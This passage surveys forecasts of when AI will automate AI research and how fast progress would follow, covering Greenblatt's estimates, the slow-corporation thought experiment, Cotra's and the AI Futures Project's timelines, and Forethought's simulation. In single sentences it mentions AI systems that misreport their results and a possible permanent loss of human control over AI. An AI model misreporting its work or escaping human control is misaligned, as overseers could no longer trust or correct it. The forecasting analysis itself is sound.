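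It is uncertain whether skill at these exercises carries over to real decisions at a frontier company. Greenblatt expects the carry-over to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Small exercises may not teach an AI which experiment to run when each one costs millions of dollars.

### How fast progress would be afterwards

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt estimated the speed-up by asking how fast research would go at the moment of full automation, whether it would then accelerate, and how far software could improve before it reached a limit.

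To estimate the starting speed, he began with the compute he expected a leading company to have around 2029 or 2030. He guessed it could run the equivalent of 100 million human workers, then cut this to 1 million because an AI would need extra computation to match the very best researchers. Running fewer copies would let each one work faster. He assumed an AI could work five times as fast as a person for three times as many hours, double its pace by handing simple steps to quicker models, and double it again through better coordination. Multiplied together, these make 60, which he rounded down to 50. This left 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed. He thought a company like OpenAI would have 2,000 to 5,000 human researchers by then, worth perhaps 200 to 400 of the very best.

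To turn extra labour into extra progress, he used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to an exponent and multiplies the results. The exponent chosen for labour greatly affects the answer. Suppose a company has 50 times as many researchers, but they provide only 7 times as much useful labour because they get in each other's way. If they also work 50 times as fast, the company has 350 times as much labour as before. If its compute stays the same, an exponent of one half makes progress √350, or about 19, times as fast. An exponent of two-thirds makes it about 50 times as fast, and one-third about 7 times.

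Greenblatt's own calculation also gave about 50. He thought this was probably too high and settled on a median of 20 or a bit less. He stressed that nobody knows how much a shortage of compute would slow the AI researchers. He would like a company such as Google to test this by giving some teams far less compute than others and measuring how much they slow down.

Better algorithms have recently raised effective compute by somewhat more than half an order of magnitude a year. At 20 times that pace, they would raise it by about ten orders of magnitude a year. Greenblatt expected progress to accelerate at first and later slow as the remaining discoveries became harder. The initial acceleration depends on r, the returns to research effort.

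Greenblatt estimated how far software could improve by comparing AI with the human brain. Training AI that matches top researchers might take about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, while a brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ over a lifetime. An AI that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore be four orders of magnitude more efficient. He thought software could become more efficient than the brain, because brains evolved under constraints that computers don't share. His median estimate was about nine further orders of magnitude, or about 13 in total.

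Greenblatt's overall median was a gain of five or six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after full automation. He equated six orders of magnitude with about five years of AI progress, or maybe four. The estimate includes chips that the company would add during the year, so it is not purely an estimate of a software intelligence explosion. In many of the models he used, most of the progress would come in the first six months.

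His estimates around this median range from progress barely faster than before automation, at the 25th percentile, to "completely insane" progress, at the 75th or 80th. He guessed that people had spent only about eight person-years building and applying models of this kind, and he called some of the data behind them "trashy".

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt again gave a median of four or five years of progress in one year. By then he thought AI was advancing faster than in earlier years, so a year of progress at the recent pace may be a bigger step than before, and the same number could be a bolder forecast.

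Greenblatt estimated that making five years of ordinary AI progress in a single year would take about eight years' worth of improvements in algorithms. Over the past few years, companies have improved their algorithms while also using far more compute. They could not expand their compute nearly as much in one year, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

His own example suggests that this may be too low. He said that today's methods, with only the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020, would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years ago. More than six years of better algorithms alone have therefore matched roughly three to three and a half years of the industry's overall progress, which also used more compute. At that ratio, five years of overall progress would take nine or ten years of better algorithms alone.

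Greenblatt's forecasts imply a probability of roughly 13% for full automation by the end of 2028 followed by a year with at least four or five years of progress. This is his 26% for full automation by then multiplied by 50%, because four or five years of progress is his median forecast for that year. His actual probability is probably somewhat higher, since he thinks that early automation and fast progress tend to go together.

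### The slow corporation

Since nobody can yet observe an automated AI company, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the opposite direction. They imagine a company with much less labour than today's and ask how badly it would do. The comparison involves three companies with the same total amount of compute, which they measure in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip:

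| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Typical mix at a fast-growing frontier company | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

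NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp has plenty of chips, but its staff have only a week to think of experiments, write the code and learn from the results.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that if losing so much labour cuts progress to a tenth or less, a similar gain in labour should raise it at least tenfold. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be slowed severely but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why more labour stops helping at about the level companies have now.

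One possible explanation is that large teams are inefficient, but the comparison already allows for this. It assumes that useful labour roughly triples when staff rise from 800 to 4,000, and again only about triples in AutomatedCorp's much larger rise from 4,000 to 200,000. Another possible explanation is that people need time to get started, so they do less in a week than a fiftieth of what they do in a year. Greenblatt accepts this to some extent and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks.

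A more serious difficulty is that companies choose their mix of labour and compute. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would produce much less with a hundredth of its water but hardly any more with a hundred times as much, because it would still have the same land. Similarly, SlowCorp could suffer badly from its lack of labour while AutomatedCorp had more labour than it could use. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. The compute used in AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the twelve years to 2025 and was still useful, so he doesn't think the two inputs have to stay within a narrow range.

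A commenter under the forum version of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replied that the limit may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. That number did not grow with total compute, because the largest models grew too. Greenblatt said he didn't understand this view well enough to answer it properly, but suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, which would allow many more full-scale tests. He thought this would give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute, which a little over four years of algorithmic improvements would make up for.

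The commenter found this strategy plausible but doubted that small experiments could always replace large ones. Researchers who worked only with models the size of GPT-2 might never have developed models that use tools or reason through problems, because models that small may be unable to learn those skills. Also, if the first year after automation brings about eight years of progress in algorithms, as Greenblatt estimated in 2026, the four years that his answer gives up would be half of the gain.

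The thought experiment puts the burden of proof on people who expect extra labour to help very little, if at all. It gives much less support to the figure of 20, which is based on a guess about how SlowCorp would perform and on the assumption that adding labour matters about as much as removing it.

### Dwarkesh Patel's objections

Before the debate, Patel doubted that automated research would bring several years of progress in one year. Afterwards he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up was plausible, although they still disagreed about several assumptions.

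He could imagine training an AI to make small models learn faster, but found it harder to imagine training one to come up with deep ideas. His example of a deep idea was scaling laws, the discovery that a model's performance improves predictably as its size, data and compute grow. He pointed out that AI had solved specific problems in mathematics but, to his knowledge, had not produced a new theory as important as group theory.

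Greenblatt replied that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in mathematics. AI already makes smaller conceptual advances, and he expects these to become more impressive. He also considers machine learning a shallow field, in which even important ideas like scaling laws take only a few minutes to explain. He is more worried that AI will lack practical intuition about experiments. For example, he thinks researchers could have used reinforcement learning to get interesting mathematical reasoning out of GPT-3 if they had got all the technical details right.

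But an idea that is easy to explain may still have been hard to find. Patel suggested that researchers will have used up the easy ideas by 2030, leaving AI with problems more like those of modern mathematics. Greenblatt conceded that this could be right. If so, AI might take over research as it is done today, but progress might then slow sooner than he expects.

Patel also asked why, if clever researchers matter so much, the breakthrough in reasoning came only after companies had vast amounts of compute. Greenblatt answered that with enough compute, a method can work even when the settings are poor or the code isn't quite right. In his view, researchers with better intuition and bug-free code would have needed less.

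He agreed that AI may struggle most with decisions about the largest experiments, which a company can run only a few times. He again suggested working with smaller models, and thinks companies already do this to some extent. As evidence, he pointed out that the price of a model's output has not risen much since GPT-4, although companies have bought far more chips. But prices only loosely indicate a model's size, because they also reflect cheaper computing and the seller's profit margin.

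None of this settles how far compute would limit an automated company. If most important discoveries depend on a few huge experiments, labour has a low exponent in the Cobb-Douglas formula and the initial speed-up could be closer to 7 than 50. The experiment Greenblatt proposed for Google would help answer this, but it would still involve far less labour per chip than an automated company would have.

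Patel's main objection was that AI progress depends on human expert data. AI companies pay programmers, lawyers and other specialists to design training tasks and write example answers, and he believes this accounts for much of the recent improvement. If so, millions of AI researchers in a data centre could still lack the knowledge to improve the next model.

Greenblatt thinks AI research has depended much less on this work. He guessed that removing the last two doublings of expert data, which would leave a quarter of it, would not make a huge difference. He thinks training tasks have improved mainly because researchers have learned what makes a good one and because AI now builds many of them. He also estimated that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

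Patel answered that oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it. He was right that a small share of spending can still be essential. The same reasoning weakens his own use of a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a company he associated with expert data. A high price doesn't show that progress would stop without such data. Greenblatt's guess about the last two doublings also doesn't settle whether expert data is essential, because progress could continue with less new expert data but fail with none.

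Experiments could narrow this disagreement. Greenblatt suggested having an AI build two training programmes, one with today's methods and very few experts, and the other with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are already running a related experiment. They train some models on 2026 data with the best methods of each year since 2019, and others on each year's data with current methods.

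Even if Patel's experiment showed that data has a large effect, that would not by itself prove his point. Greenblatt noted that pretraining text has improved mainly because researchers have become better at selecting and filtering it. AI could take over that work, so the experiment would have to separate the effect of better filtering from that of new contributions by human experts.

The objection is stronger for skills outside AI research. Patel doubts that an AI could learn to run a company or negotiate a trade deal from exercises in a data centre, because even very bright people do badly at such jobs without experience. Greenblatt expects AI to learn on the job, after practising on a wide variety of tasks that force it to adapt. He compared this with how models handle an unfamiliar codebase. In an hour they can understand it about as well as someone who has worked on it for a few weeks,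 but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

Much of Greenblatt's forecast for the period after automation depends on AI being able to learn new professions without expert data from each one. His median for AI that beats people at every job, including learning it from scratch, is around 2033, but if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the rest to follow within about a year. If each profession did require its own expert data, companies could automate AI research by 2031 and still wait much longer for AI that could do everything else.

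## Other safety researchers and forecasters

Greenblatt is one of a few people outside the AI companies who publish forecasts with dates and revise them publicly. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects AI research parity around early 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, and estimate how soon superintelligence would follow. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

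### Ajeya Cotra

In early 2026, Cotra published probabilities for four extreme events on the blog Planned Obsolescence:

| Event by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research (firing all technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%) | 10% |
| AI that beats the leading expert in every field | 5% |
| AI that could survive and multiply if all humans died | 2.5% |
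| Permanent loss of human control over some AI systems | 0.5% |

Her main route to the 5% was full automation around the middle of the year, followed by a rapid intelligence explosion. She gave no separate probability for that explosion, but one can be inferred from the table. AI that beats every expert could also do AI research, so nearly all of the 5% falls inside the 10% for automation. The table therefore implies that if automation arrived in 2026, there was about a 50% chance that AI would go on to beat every expert by the end of the year, within a few months at most.

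That 50% depends heavily on the condition that full automation happens within twelve months. At the time, Cotra thought progress would basically stop if a company fired its technical staff. Full automation that soon would have meant that AI research was much easier to automate than she believed, and the next steps would probably have been easier too. She might well give lower odds to an equally fast sequence that began in 2030.

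Later in the year she was slightly less sure that AI needs people. She still expected a company run entirely by AI agents to get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks, but she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she wouldn't be totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy, the point where it can make at least some progress alone. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy, where human researchers only get in the way, within another year. She expected the last step to be quick because a company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

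Cotra applies the same three levels to the production of AI, which includes chip factories, the machines inside them and the power plants that supply them. She expects automated research to produce AI that learns new skills from far less data than today's systems need. That AI could then learn to control robots, mine ore and make chips, and the main remaining task would be building enough machines. If Patel is right about expert data, this stage could take years longer than Cotra expects.

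She has given rougher estimates for the longer run. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she said that AI would more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. She told Wiblin there was "a pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers, a gap she described as 10,000 years of progress.

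These dates are much earlier than the one in her best-known forecast. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. That is a different event from research parity, so the gap between the dates isn't an exact measure of how far her views have moved. When she checked her forecasts for 2025, she found she had overestimated AI's performance on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated its revenue. She had predicted about $17 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, but the organisers of the forecasting survey counted $30.5 billion.

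### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates have moved

Kokotajlo became known for a blog post that forecast AI progress up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post later read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of those years. OpenAI hired him, and he left in 2024 after a public dispute. He then founded the AI Futures Project. Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND, joined him there. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year.

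Neither of them considered 2027 the median date, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview that came out in August 2026 but that he recorded before revising his forecasts in April. Their medians have since moved later and then earlier again:

| When | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI better than top experts at nearly everything | 2028 | About 2031 |
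| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| Winter 2025–26 | AI better than top experts at nearly everything | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AI better than top experts at nearly everything | About 2029 | About 2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they reported in April to their winter dates.

They moved their dates back in the winter mainly because they had found mistakes in their own model. The 2025 version assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast for as long as they stayed that productive, and it did not account for discoveries getting harder. The model also had a bug that overstated how much AI would help before it could replace programmers. Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with pointing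 out problems that led to corrections.

Together with other changes, the corrections delayed the model's date for a superhuman coder by about five years. (This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, since it requires AI to match a programming staff 30 times as large and 30 times as fast.) In December 2025 the AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to the smaller effect of early automation, and about one each to new parameter values, slower growth in chips and staff, and the compute that experiments need. The forecasters acknowledged that these revisions had changed their views more than any new evidence about AI.

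Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead changed their forecast dates in April 2026 in response to new evidence. They wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that over the previous three to five months AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. METR's time horizons had kept growing rapidly, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated AI research even sooner, so their forecasts are not fully independent of opinion inside the companies.

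Both forecasters consider a wide range of outcomes possible. In December, Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still not exist in 2050. In the interview, Lifland's own forecast was a 20% chance of the Automated Coder by the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that companies would still need human programmers in the late 2030s or 2040. One reason for the later dates is that companies can't keep expanding their chips and research staff at the current rate, so progress should slow if AI hasn't taken over by the early 2030s.

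### From task lengths to a date

Until August 2026, their model used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. This method requires guessing how the horizon will grow and how long it must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. METR plots the horizon against calendar time, but Lifland plots it against effective compute, so the projected trend changes if companies buy fewer chips or if AI speeds up research.

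Lifland puts 90% on AI's time horizon growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling needing less additional effective compute than the last. He argues that AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of any length, which amounts to an infinite horizon, and steady exponential growth would never reach that. He also thinks that the longest tasks differ from one another less than short ones do. An AI that can manage a project of 100 years' work can already plan and correct its own mistakes, so it needs few new skills for a 500-year project, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate skills.

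The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show when the curve will turn upwards. Suppose the horizon now doubles in four months and effective compute grows steadily. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. An endless series of them takes only 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If each doubling takes 5% less time, the total is 80 months, and at 1% less it is more than 33 years. Yet the first three doublings take between 10.8 and 11.9 months in all three cases, so it would be hard to distinguish the cases from a year of measurements.

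Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately draw a curve that also fitted the past but shot upwards in 2045. Lifland called the problem unavoidable for now. He had set his curve mostly by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be, before looking at what his answers implied, and had given a little weight to how well the curve matched past data.

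In December 2025, Kokotajlo tested the opposite assumption, plain exponential growth. With his other settings unchanged, the forecast date for the Automated Coder was five years later, in 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030.

### Why the two forecasters differ by two years

Lifland worked out the difference in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. He started from Kokotajlo's settings in April 2026 and replaced them with his own one at a time:

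| Settings | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| The same, but the horizon currently doubles every 4.5 months instead of every 4 | October 2028 |
| The same again, but replacing programmers takes a horizon of 125 years instead of 1 year | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's | November 2029 |

Both horizons are for an 80% success rate. The 125-year requirement equals the work that 250 programmers do in six months. Lifland thinks that he and Kokotajlo count such shared projects differently, and that Kokotajlo also expects less reliable AI to be good enough. Kokotajlo also argues that AI only needs to handle tasks up to the length at which it starts improving faster than its tasks get longer. Lifland wrote that he doesn't feel he fully understands this argument.

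The two forecasters' most extreme disagreement, a factor of 125 in the required horizon, moves the date by only fourteen months because the model assumes that doublings keep getting shorter. Reaching a horizon 125 times as long takes about seven doublings, which would take more than two and a half years at a constant 4.5 months each. If growth turned out to be merely exponential, their dates would therefore be much further apart.

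The remaining half a year or so comes from Lifland's judgement. He adds time to the date his settings produce, to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and the possibility that companies run short of training data. He did the same in 2025, when the old model gave him December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he forecast 2030. Flaws found later justified his caution. Kokotajlo's median stayed close to the model's June 2028. In December he had described a strong intuition that automated programming could not be more than five years away.

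The April update defined the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which is Cotra's parity applied to programming alone. Readers objected that no company will ever face this choice, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. The project acknowledged this weakness but said that the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

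### From automated programming to superintelligence

In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of the Automated Coder, and 60% within three years. In the interview he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. He defines superintelligence as AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, where "far better" means that its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

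Lifland's later median for the Automated Coder is mid-2030. If that forecast and the 30% are independent, they imply a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) that the Automated Coder arrives by then and superintelligence follows within a year. Lifland thinks they are not independent, because an early Automated Coder would show that AI needs less compute and research than he expected, and superintelligence would then probably need less too. His probability should therefore be somewhat above 15%.

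Lifland's 30% is compatible with Greenblatt's even odds of four or five years' worth of progress in the year after full automation. Lifland's figure is the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of an earlier point, when AI does not yet choose the experiments.

After the Automated Coder, the model is mainly about research taste. Lifland recalled that unlimited programming with no improvement in taste makes research about 15 times as fast in the model, because the company still has limited compute for experiments. Better taste gets more out of that compute, since AI with five times better taste is modeled as learning five times as much from each experiment.

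Whether this improvement sustains itself depends on two quantities. The first, which Lifland calls m, is how many factors of ten research effort gains from better taste when software becomes ten times as efficient. The second, β, is how many factors of ten cumulative research must grow to make software ten times as efficient again. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. For example, if β is 2, the next tenfold improvement takes 100 times as much cumulative research. Progress then accelerates if the last improvement made AI's taste 1,000 times as valuable (m is 3), but slows if it made it only 10 times as valuable (m is 1). The r of other models is 1/β, and their usual condition, r above 1, is the special case in which m equals 1.

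With Lifland's settings in December, m was greater than β in 38% of simulations. In his median case m was smaller than β, and if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. More chips and better programming also help, so the model still gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and 43% within three years.

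Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also design and build better chips and automate the wider economy, which he thought could matter within a few years. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to choose research that needs less compute. His 60% is well above his probability of a software intelligence explosion because it includes futures in which AI reaches superintelligence with the help of many more chips.

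Kokotajlo expects a faster transition than Lifland does, mainly because he thinks AI will improve at research taste more quickly as effective compute grows. He set this rate at 3.0 in the model, while Lifland set it at 2.1. Under Kokotajlo's April settings, superintelligence arrives one year after the Automated Coder, or 1.75 years after if only this rate is changed to Lifland's. Lifland based his estimate on how quickly AI passed through the range of human ability in other fields. He told AXRP that essentially nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of the transition than on its start date.

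They also disagree about what a late start would mean. In the model, earlier automation tends to be followed by faster progress. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the median case of *AI 2027*, roughly twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo is not sure this pattern is right, because companies would have far more chips if automation came later. The first automated researchers would probably use those chips wastefully, and could then make enormous gains just by fixing the waste.

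### The August 2026 revision

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead relied less on time horizons than before in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They moved their dates slightly earlier and added two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. They prefer the one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers.

Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. In the simple version of this method, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so it has to go from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive 21 months later, around May 2028.

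The evidence for the starting point is poor. METR found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026. However, errors in the inputs have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If the true speed-up were 1.2 times, the date would be delayed by only about a year, to the spring of 2029. A doubling time of seven and a half months would delay it by nearly as much.

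The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys. Over seven months the average answer rose from 1.25 times to 4 times, so the gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because the last survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this distorts the growth rate only if they exaggerate more over time. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

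The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue from the capability of its models and uses a guess at how much the company would earn once AI could replace its programmers. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because time horizons, programmers' speed and revenue all gave him about the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

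Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, published his own probabilities for the first time. His settings gave 70% for the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He also gave a 25% chance that the next stage, from automated programming to AI that beats top experts, would take at least six months because of some unknown series of unavoidable steps. He thinks automated chip production makes it quite unlikely that this stage would take more than five years.

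The revised model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast transitions less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, which increases the expected speed-up. He did so after seeing early work by P-Zero Research, which is developing a test of research taste. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results. The test uses tasks with checkable answers, so it may not measure the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

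The forecasters also clarified that, from August on, their dates are based on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they had not agreed whether to allow for government intervention or other deliberate delays. Halstead's 60% is therefore conditional on there being no such delays. Someone who expects more pauses like OpenAI's would give a lower probability that the Automated Coder will actually appear by January 2030.

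### Common reasons and remaining disagreements

Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt all argue that AI is taking on longer programming tasks at a rapid and fairly steady rate, that research is the next step, and that automating it would greatly speed up progress. They also rely on much of the same evidence, especially METR's time horizons, and they influence each other. Kokotajlo deferred to Greenblatt on the doubling time and used Greenblatt's private estimate of how much AI speeds up research labour. The AI Futures Project also lists Greenblatt as a co-author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, its July 2026 proposal for managing the transition. When their dates fall within a few years of each other, the agreement is therefore much weaker confirmation than it would be among independent forecasters.

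Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to come late, if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. It names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Another year of rising scores would do little to settle such a dispute, but better measurements of how much AI speeds up real work could help. Kokotajlo had asked for a reliable series of such measurements months before he adopted the method.

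The forecasters disagree about which missing abilities could hold AI back. Halstead suspects that the obstacle may be a lack of honesty and sound reasoning more than a lack of technical skill, since people still have to check the work of an AI that misreports its results. Kokotajlo takes seriously that AI learns little from experience once it is in use and that it needs far more data than a person does. But he thinks AI could automate research without overcoming either limitation, by training on a much wider range of tasks and pooling what all its copies learn. He thinks automated research would then solve both problems soon afterwards. Cotra also expects automated research to produce AI that learns from little data. If choosing good experiments turns out to require such learning, companies will have to achieve it with human researchers before they can automate research, and all of these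 dates will be too early.

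## Probabilities computed from models of AI progress

The AI Futures Project's forecasters treat their model as one guide among several. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, takes its probabilities much more directly from a simulation, which starts when AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that better software alone would then compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. They give about 40% and 10% for the same amounts of progress within four months. All four probabilities are conditional on full automation, whenever that happens.

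### The simulation

Full automation is a vague starting point, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million far better ones. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the human but thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

The model assumes compute stays constant. Companies will probably keep adding chips, so this assumption lowers the results. The model also leaves out any pauses to check safety or legal risks, which raises the results.

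The result depends on four uncertain inputs, of which Davidson and Houlden consider the last less important:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of adding more researchers in parallel (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

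For each run, a computer picks a random value for every input from these ranges. It then works out how long each successive doubling of the software takes. The published probabilities are the shares of runs that achieve three or ten years of progress in the time allowed.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to more compute and half to better software. If compute is fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. Similarly, if software improves eight times as fast as before, AI as a whole improves four times as fast. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 came three years after ChatGPT.

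Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants of the model:

| Version | 3+ years in one year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in one year | 10+ years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| Company has to train new models from scratch | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| AI speeds up research gradually before full automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Explosions in the main model tend to be very fast. Of the runs where three years of progress happen within one year, about 70% take only four months.

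Davidson and Houlden think both variants support their conclusion, but the gradual version gives nearly twice the chance of ten years of progress in one year. The gradual version begins earlier, when software is further from its limits, so they gave it a higher r and more room for improvement. Davidson has explained that with the same inputs, it would have produced a slower explosion, so the increase comes from the new inputs.

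### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. In a survey that used their definition of full automation, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Their average guess was 5 times, which corresponds to 10 times for software alone. When asked about each source of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of 28 times.

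In a simple economic formula, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace only 2.8 times (30^0.3), because they duplicate some of each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast doesn't cause duplication and raises the pace 5.5 times (30^0.5). Together, the two gains multiply the pace by 15.

Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 for the initial pace. They set it lower than most of their estimates to be cautious, partly because weaker AI will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. Greenblatt's median is 20 or a bit less.

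This input largely explains the main result. To fit three years of progress into one year, software has to advance six times as fast on average. The range that Davidson and Houlden chose gives about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least that large. If the pace then stayed constant, the probability of fitting three years of progress into one would also be about 60%, close to the 57% from the full simulation.

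The four-month figures depend more on acceleration. Three years of progress in four months requires software to advance 18 times as fast on average. Only about 21% of the initial values are that high, but 41% of runs achieve this much progress in that time.

### How r leads to acceleration

In their earlier Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson explain r with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing.

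Now suppose that the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers. The three doublings then last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. An endless series of such doublings would take only eight months, so efficiency would in theory become infinite by then. The required work triples with each doubling in the first case, which means r is about 0.63, and grows by half in the second, which means r is about 1.7. The dividing line is an r of 1, where the required work doubles each time and exactly cancels out the gain in labour.

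Davidson and Houlden's model adds that doubling the number of researchers does not double the pace. They call the size of this effect p. When software efficiency, S, doubles, research labour doubles too, which multiplies the pace by 2^p. But discoveries have become harder, which divides the pace by 2^(p/r). If r stays constant and S starts at 1, the growth rate of software is therefore

g = g₀ × S^(p(1 − 1/r)),

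where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The exponent is positive only if r is above 1. In Eth and Davidson's example p is 1, so the growth rate rises in proportion to S to the power (1 − 1/r).

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends just as much on p. If software efficiency is growing sixfold a year, g₀ is about 1.79 (the natural logarithm of 6). The equation implies that progress becomes ten times as fast after 0.9 ÷ (g₀ × the exponent) years. If p is 1, an r of 1.5 gives an exponent of one third and a wait of about 1.5 years, while an r of 1.2 gives an exponent of one sixth and a wait of about 3 years. With Davidson and Houlden's median p of 0.3, the waits are about 5 and 10 years.

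In the simulation, r also falls as software improves, and it reaches zero at the limits. Starting from its median value of 1.2, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. Before that, each doubling takes at most about 3% less time than the one before. As a result, nearly all of the speed-up comes from the initial jump when all inputs are at their medians.

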